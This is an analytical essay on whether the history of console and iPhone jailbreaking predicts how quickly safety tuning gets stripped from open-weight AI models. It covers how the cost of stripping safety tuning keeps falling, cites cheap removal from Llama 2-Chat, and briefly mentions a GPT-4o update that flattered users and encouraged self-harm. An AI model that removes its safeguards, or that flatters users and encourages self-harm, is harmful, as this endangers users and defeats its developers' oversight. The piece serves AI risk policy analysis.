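# Device unlocking as a precedent for the removal of safety tuning from open-weight AI models

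## Device locks, safety tuning and what a precedent would have to show

Most games consoles and phones, and many routers, have a device lock, which is hardware and software that lets the device run only code its maker has approved. Since the 1980s, hobbyists, security researchers and rival companies have looked for ways round these locks, often successfully. AI companies that publish their models for anyone to download now face a problem that looks similar. They train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and other people then remove the refusals.

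Device locks have a four-decade history, while open AI models have existed for only a few years. If the two are alike in the right ways, a company or a regulator could use the older record to estimate roughly how long the refusals in a new model will last, and whether the company can do anything once they are gone. Whether they are alike in those ways depends first on how each kind of protection works.

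### How a device lock works

The iPhone follows the usual design. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor first runs a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip is made. This program contains a public key, a number that can be used to check Apple's digital signature but not to produce one. The program uses the key to check the next program, the bootloader, and starts it only if its signature is genuine. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If the bootloader fails its check, the phone stops, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

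Only Apple has the secret key that makes the signatures, so an operating system that anyone else has altered will not start. MIT's *Case Study* (2023), a set of course notes on iPhone security, gives two reasons for the arrangement. It keeps criminals from persuading people to install a doctored version, and it keeps owners from installing a customised one that would bypass Apple's rules about apps.

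People can get past such a lock without breaking the mathematics of the signature. Approved programs contain mistakes, as all software does, and some mistakes let people run code that the maker never signed. Once a flaw is public, the maker usually releases a patch, an update that corrects it, and the search for flaws starts again. This only works if the maker can still change the faulty code. The MIT notes describe a flaw in the iPhone's read-only start-up program, which no update can change, so Apple could never repair the phones it had already sold. However, owners who used the flaw had to repeat the procedure every time they restarted the phone.

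Two kinds of software tend to follow once a device is unlocked. Homebrew is software that hobbyists write for a device without its maker's approval, such as a home-made game for a console. Custom firmware replaces the device's built-in software altogether. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of OpenWrt for routers and Rockbox for music players. Writing custom firmware requires understanding the hardware well enough to run every component, and an error can leave the device permanently unusable. Most owners could never do it. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues argue that these owners have depended on an expert having already done the work and packaged it. OpenWrt now supports nearly 2,300 devices, and for each one somebody first had to examine the original firmware.

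### What safety tuning changes, and what it leaves alone

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each node in the model's network acts on the others, and so determine what the model produces for a given input. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

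Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Safety tuning comes later. The developer trains the model on further data, including examples of how to refuse a harmful request, and this adjusts the same weights until refusal becomes the likely response. Safety tuning does not add a separate component that contains the refusals, and it does not reliably erase what the model already knows. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the experiments on this point, describing such safety behaviour as shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

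A company that keeps its weights private has other protections, because users can reach the model only through the company's service. When somebody uses ChatGPT, for example, the request goes to OpenAI's servers, where the company can filter both requests and answers. It can also monitor for patterns of misuse and close the accounts of people who break its rules.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor traffic or close a user's account, because the model runs on the user's own machine, which need not even have an internet connection. A filter may come with the download, but it is a separate program that the user can leave off. Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both call this trivial. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reaches the same conclusion in *How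 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that refusal training, one of the few techniques left, is often easy to reverse.

An iPhone checks a signature before it starts its operating system. Open-weight models have no equivalent check, because an ordinary computer will run whatever weights its owner loads, altered or not. The only obstacle to altering a model is the effort the change takes, which researchers call tamper resistance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, compares the task to designing a clock that someone holding it could not make show a certain time, even with a toolkit.

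### A borrowed word

AI has already borrowed the word "jailbreak" from phones, where it means removing a device's software restrictions. Fortune (2023) described the AI term as a homage to that practice, and a survey of the research, *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024), also traces the concept to smartphones. The meaning changed when the word moved to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking in its glossary as writing prompts that get round a system's safeguards. These prompts don't change the model's weights, and people also use them on closed chatbots.

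A jailbroken phone is more like a modified model than a chatbot given a clever prompt. A modified model is a copy of an open-weight model whose safety tuning a third party has weakened or removed. As with the phone, the user changes the software itself, and the restriction stays off. *Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the metaphor because a clever prompt does not free a chatbot from its limits and only replaces the assistant's familiar limits with unknown ones. That may be right about prompts, but the objection is much weaker when applied to changes in the weights.

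Nobody seems to have compared device unlocking with the removal of safety tuning at length. Mandel and colleagues discuss locked devices and open-weight models in a single paper, but they focus on how AI now helps people unlock devices.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that every device lock is soon broken needs qualifying. In *Breaking the console*, a history of console security, Prado writes that for every lock "there has always been someone determined to pick it", but later adds that the attackers need enough resources and motivation. The programmer Michael Steil told a hacker conference in 2007 that any system a maker locks down will eventually be hacked. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), which includes a table of consoles and other gadgets, he made the narrower claim that no *popular* locked system had yet escaped. Breaking a lock can also take a long time. Schneier, in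 *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reports a break that came more than a decade after the console went on sale.

The weak form, which includes these conditions, holds that popular locks attract workarounds and that motive and cost determine how quickly they appear. Steil's own account of the PlayStation 3, which held out for more than three years, supports the weak form. Sony at first let owners install Linux, and Steil thinks this removed the main reason skilled hobbyists had for attacking the console. Several readers objected that hackers had been after pirated games all along, but that explanation also depends on motive.

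The cost of expert labour matters as much, and it is changing. Mandel and colleagues describe an engineer who wanted to unlock the paid features of an obsolete signal generator. Tracing the relevant check by hand took about a day. An AI coding agent then produced a working result in about an hour. Unlocking dates from the 2000s reflect the cost of expert labour at that time, so even a sound record of device unlocking may overstate present waiting times.

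The two forms lead to different advice for a developer about to release a model. Under the strong form, the developer should assume that someone will remove the safety tuning almost at once and that money spent on toughening it is mostly wasted. Under the weak form, how long the tuning lasts depends on the model. A popular model that runs on a laptop might lose its refusals within days, while an obscure or very large one might keep them for some time. Paying to delay removal can then be worthwhile, and the Effective Altruism Forum post defends safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences.

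### Three measures

First-workaround time is the time from a product's release to the first public way round its lock. It excludes private workarounds, because outsiders cannot date them, so it is at best an upper limit on how long the lock held. It also depends on what counts as a workaround. Steil gives twelve months for the Xbox 360, counting up to the first method that could run homebrew. Readers pointed to a separate modification of the disc drive, which let the console play copied games. The end point is even less clear for AI models because, as conceded in the forum post, there is no clean moment at which a safeguard breaks. The date when someone first publishes a modified model is a workable substitute, though that model may still refuse some requests or have lost some of its ability.

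Cost per further user is the money, skill and effort that each later user needs once the first workaround exists. It can stay high even after someone has broken the lock. Mandel and colleagues describe a man whose energy meter stopped working when its maker went bankrupt, and who revived it with the help of an AI agent. Each meter has its own key, so every other owner has to repeat the work. It can also include something the user gives up. Prado points out that people who unlock a PlayStation 4 lose access to Sony's online network.

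For AI models, this measure covers both the cost of removing the safety tuning oneself and the effort of downloading a copy that somebody else has already modified. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety tuning from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In May 2026 the head of an AI security company told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough. Downloading a modified copy takes very little skill. Security engineers call this situation "break once, break everywhere." But Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about the highly motivated few.

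Vendor repair is the maker's power to restore a broken lock on copies already in users' hands. Updates repeatedly disabled the tools that hobbyists had built for Roomba vacuum cleaners and Tuya smart-home devices, according to Mandel and colleagues. Apple could not restore the lock on iPhones with the faulty start-up program. Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but the old copies still work. Websites that host models can take modified ones down, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts off many casual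 users. Takedowns increase the effort required of each further user, but they do not repair copies already downloaded.

### The trouble with lists of broken devices

Most of the evidence for the strong form consists of lists, and the lists have a selection problem. Steil's 2010 table contains thirteen devices, all of them broken. The table would look the same whether hobbyists had attacked thirteen locked devices and beaten every one, or shops had sold two hundred locked devices and nobody had attacked the other 187. People write up the locks they defeat, but hardly anyone records failed attempts or the locked devices that no hobbyist cared about.

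The 2007 version of Steil's table did include one device that nobody had yet broken, the PlayStation 3, and the prediction about it came true. But Nintendo's GameCube, also in the table, had a rather weak lock and still lasted a year, because, Steil thinks, the people able to break it were busy with the more powerful Xbox. If lack of attention can protect a major console for a year, it could protect an obscure device permanently. The choice of devices is also open to dispute. One reader asked why Sega's Dreamcast was missing, and another replied that it had needed no hacking.

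Lists of broken locks also make locks seem quicker to break than they are. Suppose five out of ten locks are broken after one year and the other five are still intact after ten years. The average for the broken locks is one year, although half the locks lasted at least ten times as long. The Xbox One would have been absent from any such list for over a decade. Restricting the claim to popular systems does not help much unless someone defines "popular" beforehand, since a defender of the strong form can always say that an unbroken device was not popular enough.

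Counts of modified models have the same weakness, because they leave out the models that nobody touched. A better design picks the models first and then tests them. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes such a study, in which researchers selected 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and were able to tamper with all of them. This is good evidence that removal is possible for popular models. It does not show how soon outsiders would have done it, or whether they would have tried with less popular models.

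A useful precedent would need cases chosen for some reason other than the lock's failure, including some in which the lock held or the maker opened it voluntarily. The causes of unlocking would also have to apply to AI models. Steil's hobbyists mostly wanted to run Linux and their own programs. The uses of modified models that NPR found included pornography, security research and advice on scam calls. These are different groups, perhaps of very different sizes, and the timing of the first group's work on a console in 2006 need not hold for the second.

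## Game consoles, 1999 to 2026

Michael Steil's table of hacked devices is the nearest thing to a data set on how long console locks last. Steil showed it as a slide at a hacker congress in 2007 and updated it three years later in *Playstation 3 Hacking*. Eight of its thirteen devices are games consoles:

| Console | Year | Protection | Time to first hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | unknown | unknown |
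| GameCube | 2001 | encrypted start-up | 12 months |
| Xbox | 2001 | encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | signed and encrypted programs | 6 months |
| PlayStation Portable (PSP) | 2004 | signed start-up and programs | 2 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, fuses, isolated processor core | 4 years |
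| Wii | 2006 | encrypted start-up | 1 month |

A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating system that limits what the operating system can do. The fuses are tiny components in the chip, each of which the maker can blow only once, for example to stop owners from reinstalling older software.

The remaining devices are a pay-television receiver, the dbox2, and four Apple products. The dbox2 was hacked after three months. For the iPod, Steil gives only an upper limit of a year. The three later Apple products, including the iPhone, were each hacked within about two weeks.

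Eleven of the thirteen devices have a definite figure for how long their locks lasted, ranging from one day for the iPad to four years for the PlayStation 3. The median is three months, the figure for the dbox2. The mean is higher, at about eight months, because the PlayStation 3 alone accounts for more than half of the total. The seven consoles with a figure have a median of six months, which is a better starting point for estimating how long a console lock will last, since Apple's products lower the overall median.

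Steil thought that better-protected devices generally lasted longer before they were hacked. The table supports this only roughly. The Wii had little protection and was hacked in a month, but the PlayStation 3 lasted four times as long as the Xbox 360 with almost the same protections. Steil also thought that devices were being hacked faster as more people took up hacking. The consoles do not show this trend, since the Wii and the PlayStation 3, both from 2006, were the fastest and slowest in the table to be hacked.

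The table also groups very different events together. One reader pointed out that hackers broke the first Xbox, listed at four months, through start-up code that Microsoft could not update, while the Xbox 360 hack, listed at twelve months, used a software flaw that an update could fix, so only the first break was permanent. Another reader said that homebrew on the Xbox 360 became practical only in late 2009 or early 2010, and only on some consoles. That would make the wait about four years, though the median for consoles would still be six months. A table like this cannot show how many owners used a hack, what it cost them, or whether the maker later repaired the lock.

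### Hobbyists and pirates

Steil argues that hobbyists break locks first, to run their own programs or the free operating system Linux, and that pirates then reuse their work. He said in 2007 that this was true of every system in the table.

fail0verflow's *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)*, a 2013 post by a group of hackers who had worked on the Wii and the PlayStation 3, gives the same account of every console after the PlayStation 2. It also gives a technical reason. To run homebrew, somebody has to write new software for hardware that the maker has not documented. Loading copied games takes only a small change once someone else has done that work. The post's author had written an unreleased game loader for the Wii in a couple of hundred lines, using existing homebrew software.

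Steil's readers disputed his account fiercely. One asked whether companies selling $150 modification chips really expected hobbyists to buy them. The same reader said he had developed a hack for piracy and had added anti-piracy features only to protect himself. A defender called Felix replied that companies nearly always turned an existing hack into a product. He argued that few investors would pay for a search for flaws that might find nothing.

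This dispute is hard to settle from testimony, because the hobbyists had legal reasons to play down piracy and the most damaging statement against them is anonymous. The answer also depends on what counts as getting round the lock. Steil and fail0verflow both leave out modifications of the disc drive, which let people play copied games. The one for the Xbox 360 appeared in 2006, before the first homebrew, so hobbyists came first on that console only if such modifications don't count.

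The hacking group fail0verflow chose not to publish its method for breaking the security of Nintendo's Wii U. By its own account, it had broken almost all of that security within about 30 days of the console's launch. It gave about 31 trusted people access and waited for one of them to start building a homebrew system, but nobody did. By then a $25 Raspberry Pi, a small computer with no such lock, was about as powerful as the Wii, and owners no longer needed a console to run homebrew. The group had published its earlier work on the PlayStation 3, and the main results had been piracy and legal trouble.

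The Wii U's lock was weak, though for a while it looked strong in the public record. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* reports that other people eventually released hacks for it, and that a piracy tool soon became one of the main uses of those hacks. The recorded time to a first workaround can be long simply because people who have one see no reason to publish it.

In 2013 the group thought that homebrew on closed consoles had probably lost its appeal. Two years later it had Linux running on a PlayStation 4, and explained that it still found console hacking fun. Cheap open computers remove the practical reason for homebrew, but some people will still try to unlock a device because it is difficult.

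Steil's account describes fairly well who first gets unapproved programs running on a console. It is much less informative about who uses the hack afterwards, and fail0verflow itself said that most of those users on the PlayStation 3 were pirates. A console maker that satisfies hobbyists may delay a hack, provided that nobody else is willing to develop one.

### The PlayStation 3

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with an option called Other OS, which let any owner install Linux. It also sponsored the work of adapting Linux to the console. The hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, but Steil thinks most hobbyists were content with what they had. Nobody published a hack for about three years.

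In September 2009 Sony began selling a slimmer PlayStation 3 without Other OS, the feature that let owners install another operating system. In January 2010 the American hacker George Hotz gained access to the console's hypervisor, although owners could not yet use this to unlock their consoles. In April Sony released an update that removed Other OS from the older consoles too. Owners who refused the update lost access to all online features.

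The PlayStation 3's lock was broken in August 2010, when an Australian company called OzMods announced a USB device that let the console run copied games and homebrew. Hobbyists worked out what the device did and reproduced it on other hardware, so owners no longer had to buy it. On 29 December, in a hacker congress talk called *Console Hacking 2010*, bushing, marcan and sven (2010) presented further flaws and explained how to bring Linux back. They note in their summary that the first hacks came soon after Sony removed Other OS.

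Steil believes that Sony's removal of Other OS caused the PlayStation 3 to be hacked. If Sony had kept the feature, he wrote, the console would have been the first system that nobody ever hacked. But a company hacked it before the hobbyists did, apparently to sell a piracy tool, and Steil concedes that this had not happened with any earlier device in his table.

One of Steil's readers also objected that Sony removed Other OS because of Hotz's attack, so the removal could not have been Hotz's motive. Steil replied that Hotz began work after the slim model had appeared without the option. Both may be right, because Sony removed Other OS twice. The slim model came out four months before Hotz's result and could have prompted his attack. The April update came three months after the result and looks like a response. Another reader thought that Hotz attacked the console simply because nobody else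 had succeeded.

Readers made a similar argument about the USB device, doubting that anyone could have developed, tested and manufactured it in the four months between April and August. That objection is good if the April update was the motive, but weaker if the developers started when the slim model came out, eleven months before their announcement. Steil does not know when they started.

Other OS may also have helped the attackers. According to one reader, Hotz used it to find a way past the console's security, and Steil concedes that Hotz's work may have given the makers of the USB device a starting point. An official way to run Linux can reduce the number of people who want to break a lock while making it easier to break for those who still want to.

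Later events cast some doubt on Steil's view. After the lock was broken, fail0verflow released software that made Linux work on the console again, but found little interest beyond the people who had already been using Other OS. This suggests that the group whose motive Steil describes was small. He could still be right, since a few skilled and annoyed people are enough to break a lock. The PlayStation 3 is good evidence that a maker can allow hobbyist software for years without losing control of its console, but much weaker evidence that withdrawing the permission caused the break.

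### One lock, three groups of attackers

Steil (2005) had already given a more general reason to expect that allowing Linux would protect a lock. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* lists three things that Microsoft wanted to prevent on the first Xbox: running Linux, publishing software without Microsoft's approval, and playing copied games. Microsoft sold the console at a loss and made its money on games, so it did not want people to buy an Xbox as a cheap Linux computer.

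Microsoft used one security system to block Linux, homebrew software and pirated games. It rejected any software that did not come from Microsoft or was not on its original disc. One system is easier to build than three and has fewer points to attack, but it also meant that Linux programmers, homebrew developers and pirates, who otherwise had little in common, could work together to defeat it.

Consistent with this argument, hackers broke the Xbox before the GameCube and the PlayStation 2 and developed more workarounds for it than for either rival. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and Steil suggests that this kept the Linux programmers away and gained Sony some time. It is impossible to say how much, because his table has no figure for the PlayStation 2. Steil also admits that the Xbox may have been broken first because its security was the weakest of the three. The seventeen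 design mistakes listed in his paper strongly support that explanation.

Steil's reasoning about the Xbox also applies to safety tuning. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it refuse to write erotic fiction or answer legitimate questions about computer security. People who want any of these things then have a reason to remove the safety tuning, and they can all use the same modified model. If Steil is right, a developer whose model refuses fewer harmless requests should have fewer people trying to remove its safety tuning.

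### The Xbox One

Microsoft put the Xbox One on sale in November 2013. At a conference in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The lock had lasted more than twelve years, about 25 times the median for the consoles in Steil's table.

Gaasedelen's method gives complete control of the console. It exploits a weakness in the chip itself, so Microsoft cannot fix it with an update, as Schneier notes. But few owners are likely to benefit. According to KitGuru, the method works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X. Pure Xbox (2026) adds that it requires several hardware modifications and is very difficult. Each owner has to repeat that work on their own console. The Xbox One therefore did badly on vendor repair and very well on the other two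 measures.

Microsoft attributes the Xbox One's long resistance to hacking to good design. Tony Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk that Microsoft's security team published, explains that the designers assumed an attacker would have the console open on a workbench. They treated everything the processor read from the hard disk, flash storage or even working memory as possibly altered, and they had a special chip made with the manufacturer AMD to deal with this. The first Xbox, by contrast, consisted largely of ordinary PC parts because Microsoft had been in a hurry. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* also credits the console's layered defences and hardened start-up process.

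Another possible reason is that hobbyists did not need to break the Xbox One. Microsoft offers an official developer mode on the console and its successors. An owner who switches it on can run their own programs, but cannot play ordinary games until they switch back. This is close to what Steil would have recommended, because it gives hobbyists what they want without helping pirates. However, Microsoft opened the mode to ordinary owners only in 2016. By then the Xbox One had gone unbroken for longer than every console in Steil's table except the PlayStation 3, so the mode cannot explain why it was not broken in its early years.

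Pirates may have had little reason to attack it either. Shortly before the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 came out, fail0verflow dismissed both as "glorified PCs" with little to offer beyond exclusive games and perhaps new controllers. But Microsoft has released many of its Xbox games for Windows too, so somebody who wants a free copy can look for the PC version.

The PlayStation 4 is the obvious comparison to the Xbox One, since it went on sale in the same month and was also similar to a PC. Sources appear to conflict on whether it had been broken by 2019, mostly because they define a break differently. Chen said that year that it was as unbroken as the Xbox One, meaning that nobody had cracked either console "to enable piracy or cheating." Press reports date its break to 2016. But the group fail0verflow had shown Linux running on a PlayStation 4 in December 2015, and other teams had also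 gained control of the core of its operating system by then. Fail0verflow did not release its method, and it returned to the subject a year later in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, *Console Hacking 2016*.

The PlayStation 4 lasted between two and three years before the first workaround. Chen uses a different, narrower test, but it is doubtful that the PlayStation 4 passes even that one, because by 2018 people were playing copied games on consoles with older system software.

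The correct date makes the comparison more useful, because it shows that the Xbox One went unbroken at least four times as long as the PlayStation 4, a similar console released at the same time. The PlayStation 4 had no developer mode for ordinary owners, and Sony kept more of its games off the PC. Either fact could explain the difference by giving hackers more reason to break the PlayStation 4. But direct evidence shows that the designs also differed. The hackers of fail0verflow, who had broken the PlayStation 4 entirely through software, described its internal barriers as mediocre and saw little reason to try hardware attacks. Gaasedelen needed a hardware attack to break the Xbox One and, according to the account Schneier quotes, had to build new instruments to see what the console was doing.

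Gaasedelen's motives are also evidence that lack of interest does not fully explain why the lock lasted. KitGuru reports that Gaasedelen was motivated by the technical challenge and a wish to keep old consoles repairable, and neither a developer mode nor a PC version of a game would satisfy those motives. Gaasedelen had published work on Xbox security for several years before succeeding. If the lock had been easy to break and had lasted only because few people wanted to break it, one determined person should have needed much less time.

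Good design therefore seems to be the main reason, although the explanations overlap. Gaasedelen said that many people had assumed the task was impossible, so the design also reduced the number who tried. Someone with a strong reason to persist might have succeeded sooner, but the developer mode and the PC versions probably meant that fewer people had one.

A company that releases model weights cannot copy Microsoft's chip, because users run the model on their own computers, but it can imitate the developer mode. It would give people an approved way to do harmless things, so that they don't have to remove the safety tuning to do them.

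### A flaw that Nintendo could fix only in new consoles

The Nintendo Switch had the same kind of problem as the Xbox One, with much worse results for Nintendo. In 2018, about a year after the console went on sale, fail0verflow released a way to run Linux and other unapproved software on it. The flaw was in the read-only start-up program, as it was on the iPhones that Apple could not repair, so Nintendo could fix it only in future chips.

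Microsoft could not repair the lock on the 2013 Xbox One either, but breaking it is harder for each further user. An Xbox One owner needs specialist skills and has to alter the hardware, whereas fail0verflow advertised its Switch method as needing no modification. One unrepairable break can therefore reach far more people than another.

The Switch also shows why hackers find it hard to keep such a flaw secret. fail0verflow had become wary of publishing because earlier releases had mostly helped pirates. But several people had found this flaw independently, and the group thought other homebrew teams were bound to release it. Here, too, hobbyists published early partly because they feared that a team selling piracy chips would do so first.

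An open-weight model is like a Switch made before the flaw was fixed. Its developer cannot repair the copies already in use, and once someone has worked out how to remove the safety tuning, others need little skill to do the same.

### AI systems and console flaws in 2026

In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid published what seems to be the first jailbreak of the Nintendo Switch 2, made with the help of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. News reports gave the AI much of the credit, but Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, is more cautious. Codex first tried to get unapproved code to run without help, and failed. The jailbreak then took about two weeks of substantial effort. Codex did all the work of adding new characters to the racing game *Mario Kart World*, a demonstration that took a day.

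The jailbreak was also limited. It could not run copied games, according to *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026), and it stopped working whenever the owner switched the console off. GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbroken for the first time thanks to AI* reported that each user needed a particular $25 game from Nintendo's online shop. Nintendo appears to have withdrawn the game from sale within days. An update closed the flaw on 10 November, less than three weeks after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak, according to a post quoted in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026).

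Steil's table contradicts Parreno's claim of "record time". The Switch 2 had been on sale for about sixteen months when it was broken, longer than six of the seven consoles with a figure in the table. If anything, the comparison makes the older locks look stronger than they were, since several of those early breaks also let people play copied games. Two weeks of work is very quick, but the work began late. AI may have cut the labour needed to break a console without yet making the first workaround arrive sooner after release than it did twenty years ago.

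On the PlayStation 5, AI's clearest effect has been that several people find the same flaw. In March 2026 Andy Nguyen, a Google security engineer who hacks consoles under the name TheFlow, showed a PlayStation 5 running Linux and *Grand Theft Auto 5*. The method worked only on consoles with older system software. Nguyen was preparing a version for consoles with newer software, which relied on an unpublished flaw in the hypervisor. He planned to keep that flaw secret until after the release of *Grand Theft Auto 6* in November, because players would need Sony's latest software to buy the game and he wanted them to be able to have both the game and Linux.

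The plan failed because others found the flaw too. Zwiezen's *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* (2026) reports that a hacker called Jordy found it independently with an AI tool, and that Nguyen asked him to keep quiet. When a third person found it, Jordy decided it would not stay secret for long and reported it to Sony on 15 September. The third person had also used AI, according to 3DM's *黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sony paid Jordy $50,000, as CriticalPixel's *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes* (2026) also reports. Nguyen gave up the Linux project and complained that the field now consisted of beginners using AI to write hacks they did not understand.

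Hackers have independently found the same flaws before, as they did on the Switch. If AI makes this more common, a group like fail0verflow can no longer keep a working method private for a year while it decides what to do, because somebody else will publish or sell it. The interval between private and public workarounds, which made the Wii U look more secure than it was, should then shrink.

In this case the flaw went to Sony, so the AI tool helped the console's maker, but that depended on the reward. Earlier in September, Jordy had reported two other flaws through the same bounty service and learned that he would not be paid because somebody had already reported them. He then announced that a hack using them would soon be public, according to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026). When there was money for a flaw, within the same two weeks, he kept to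 the private channel. Steil's categories of hobbyists and pirates do not cover somebody like Jordy, for whom Sony itself can be the best buyer.

AI's role in the general pace of PlayStation 5 hacking is less clear. Around the end of September, a new hack appeared that worked on system software Sony had released as recently as July. Hackers had previously needed months to find each new exploit, and owners who wanted to use it had to avoid updates in the meantime. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, suspects that AI coding tools explain the change but says that nobody can know without asking the hackers. The approaching release of *Grand Theft Auto 6* is another possible explanation, because hackers have a reason to work faster when people cannot yet play an eagerly awaited game on a PC.

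Sony has responded by patching the console's software more often. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) reported that by 21 October hackers seemed to be breaking new versions almost as fast as Sony released them. On 3 December Sony released its fourth update in six weeks, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026).

Frequent updates work for Sony because most players want to install them. A player who stays on old software to keep a hack cannot use the online shop or buy new games sold only there. AI can speed up the search for flaws, but it can also help Sony find and fix them, and Sony can still send updates to consoles in people's homes. The developer of an open-weight model gets no such benefit from faster fixes. Someone with a modified copy loses nothing by keeping it, unless a later model is good enough to make them want to switch.

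## The iPhone: why public jailbreaks became rare

Apple's devices had the shortest times to a first break in Steil's table. Hackers got past the lock on the first iPhone 11 days after it went on sale in June 2007. But by August 2026, the iPhone 16 had been on sale for almost two years without a public jailbreak. The first iPhone's quick break was a poor guide to how secure Apple's later phones would be.

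### From eleven days to three years

Early jailbreaks were free and easy to use. From October 2007, owners could remove Apple's restrictions by opening a web page on the phone. Apple issued a new version of the iPhone's operating system, now called iOS, about once a year, and hackers usually released a jailbreak for it within months. The first jailbreak for each year's new iPhone came about three months after iOS 7 in 2013, five weeks after iOS 8 and four weeks after iOS 9. In February 2013, people downloaded more than seven million copies of a new jailbreak in four days.

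iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren’t released as frequently as they once were*, an article from 2024, dates the slowdown to iOS 10 or 11. iOS 15, released in 2021, went about a year without a public jailbreak, even on older phones. Owners who wanted a full jailbreak for iOS 17, released in September 2023, had to wait until 7 August 2026.

On that day the developer Lars Fröder released a jailbreak that also covered iOS 26. (Apple skipped the numbers from 19 to 25.) MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) gives the wait for iOS 26 as 326 days. The wait for iOS 17 was almost three years. Because a single release opened both versions, the newer one was bound to have the shorter wait, so the difference isn't evidence that Apple's lock had become weaker. A better measure is the time since the previous advance, the jailbreak for iOS 16, which was at least two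 years because that jailbreak was already out when iDownloadBlog published its article.

### Which iPhones have a public jailbreak now

iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide*, last updated on the day of Fröder's release, lists the newest version of iOS that the public can jailbreak on each model:

| iPhone | On sale from | Newest version with a public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 6s, 7 and first SE | 2015–2016 | 15.8.8 |
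| 8 and X | 2017 | 16.7.16 |
| XS and XR | 2018 | 18.7.1 |
| 11 and second SE | 2019–2020 | 26.0.1 |
| 12 to 15 and third SE | 2020–2023 | 17.3.1 |
| 16 and 17 | 2024–2025 | none |

Whether an iPhone can be jailbroken depends as much on its software version as on its model. An iPhone 15 can be jailbroken only if its owner has not updated it since early 2024. An iPhone 11 needs software from September 2025, and Apple had already released iOS 26.6 by the time the jailbreak came out (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6*, 2026). Phones from 2017 and earlier are the exception, because they have a flaw that no update can fix.

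Among iPhones, the iOS 26 jailbreak worked only on the 11 family and the second-generation SE. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* reported that it worked on two generations of Apple chips. That made it sound broader than it was, because the iPhones with the older chip, the XS and XR, cannot run iOS 26.

### More flaws for one jailbreak

On iPhones up to the X, one flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, was often enough for a jailbreak. Apple's chips from the iPhone XS onwards have extra protections for the kernel's memory. According to iDownloadBlog, developers now need both a kernel flaw and a way round each of these protections. For iOS 16 they had a kernel flaw, but they got a way round the protections only after the security company Kaspersky had exposed a spying campaign against iPhones.

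If a jailbreak needs three flaws, and each independently has a 50% chance of becoming public in a given year, the chance that all three become public that year is one in eight. In practice the odds are worse, because Apple fixes the flaws it knows about while developers wait for the others. The jailbreak developer Luca Todesco showed a slide reading "Apple is seriously winning" at a conference in October 2022.

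The August 2026 release is a rough test of how much the chips matter. The iPhone 11 and the iPhone 17 can both run iOS 26.0.1, but only the iPhone 11 has a public jailbreak for it. Apple's newer hardware explains this much better than lack of interest does, since hobbyists would presumably rather unlock a new phone than one from 2019.

### Updates that only go one way

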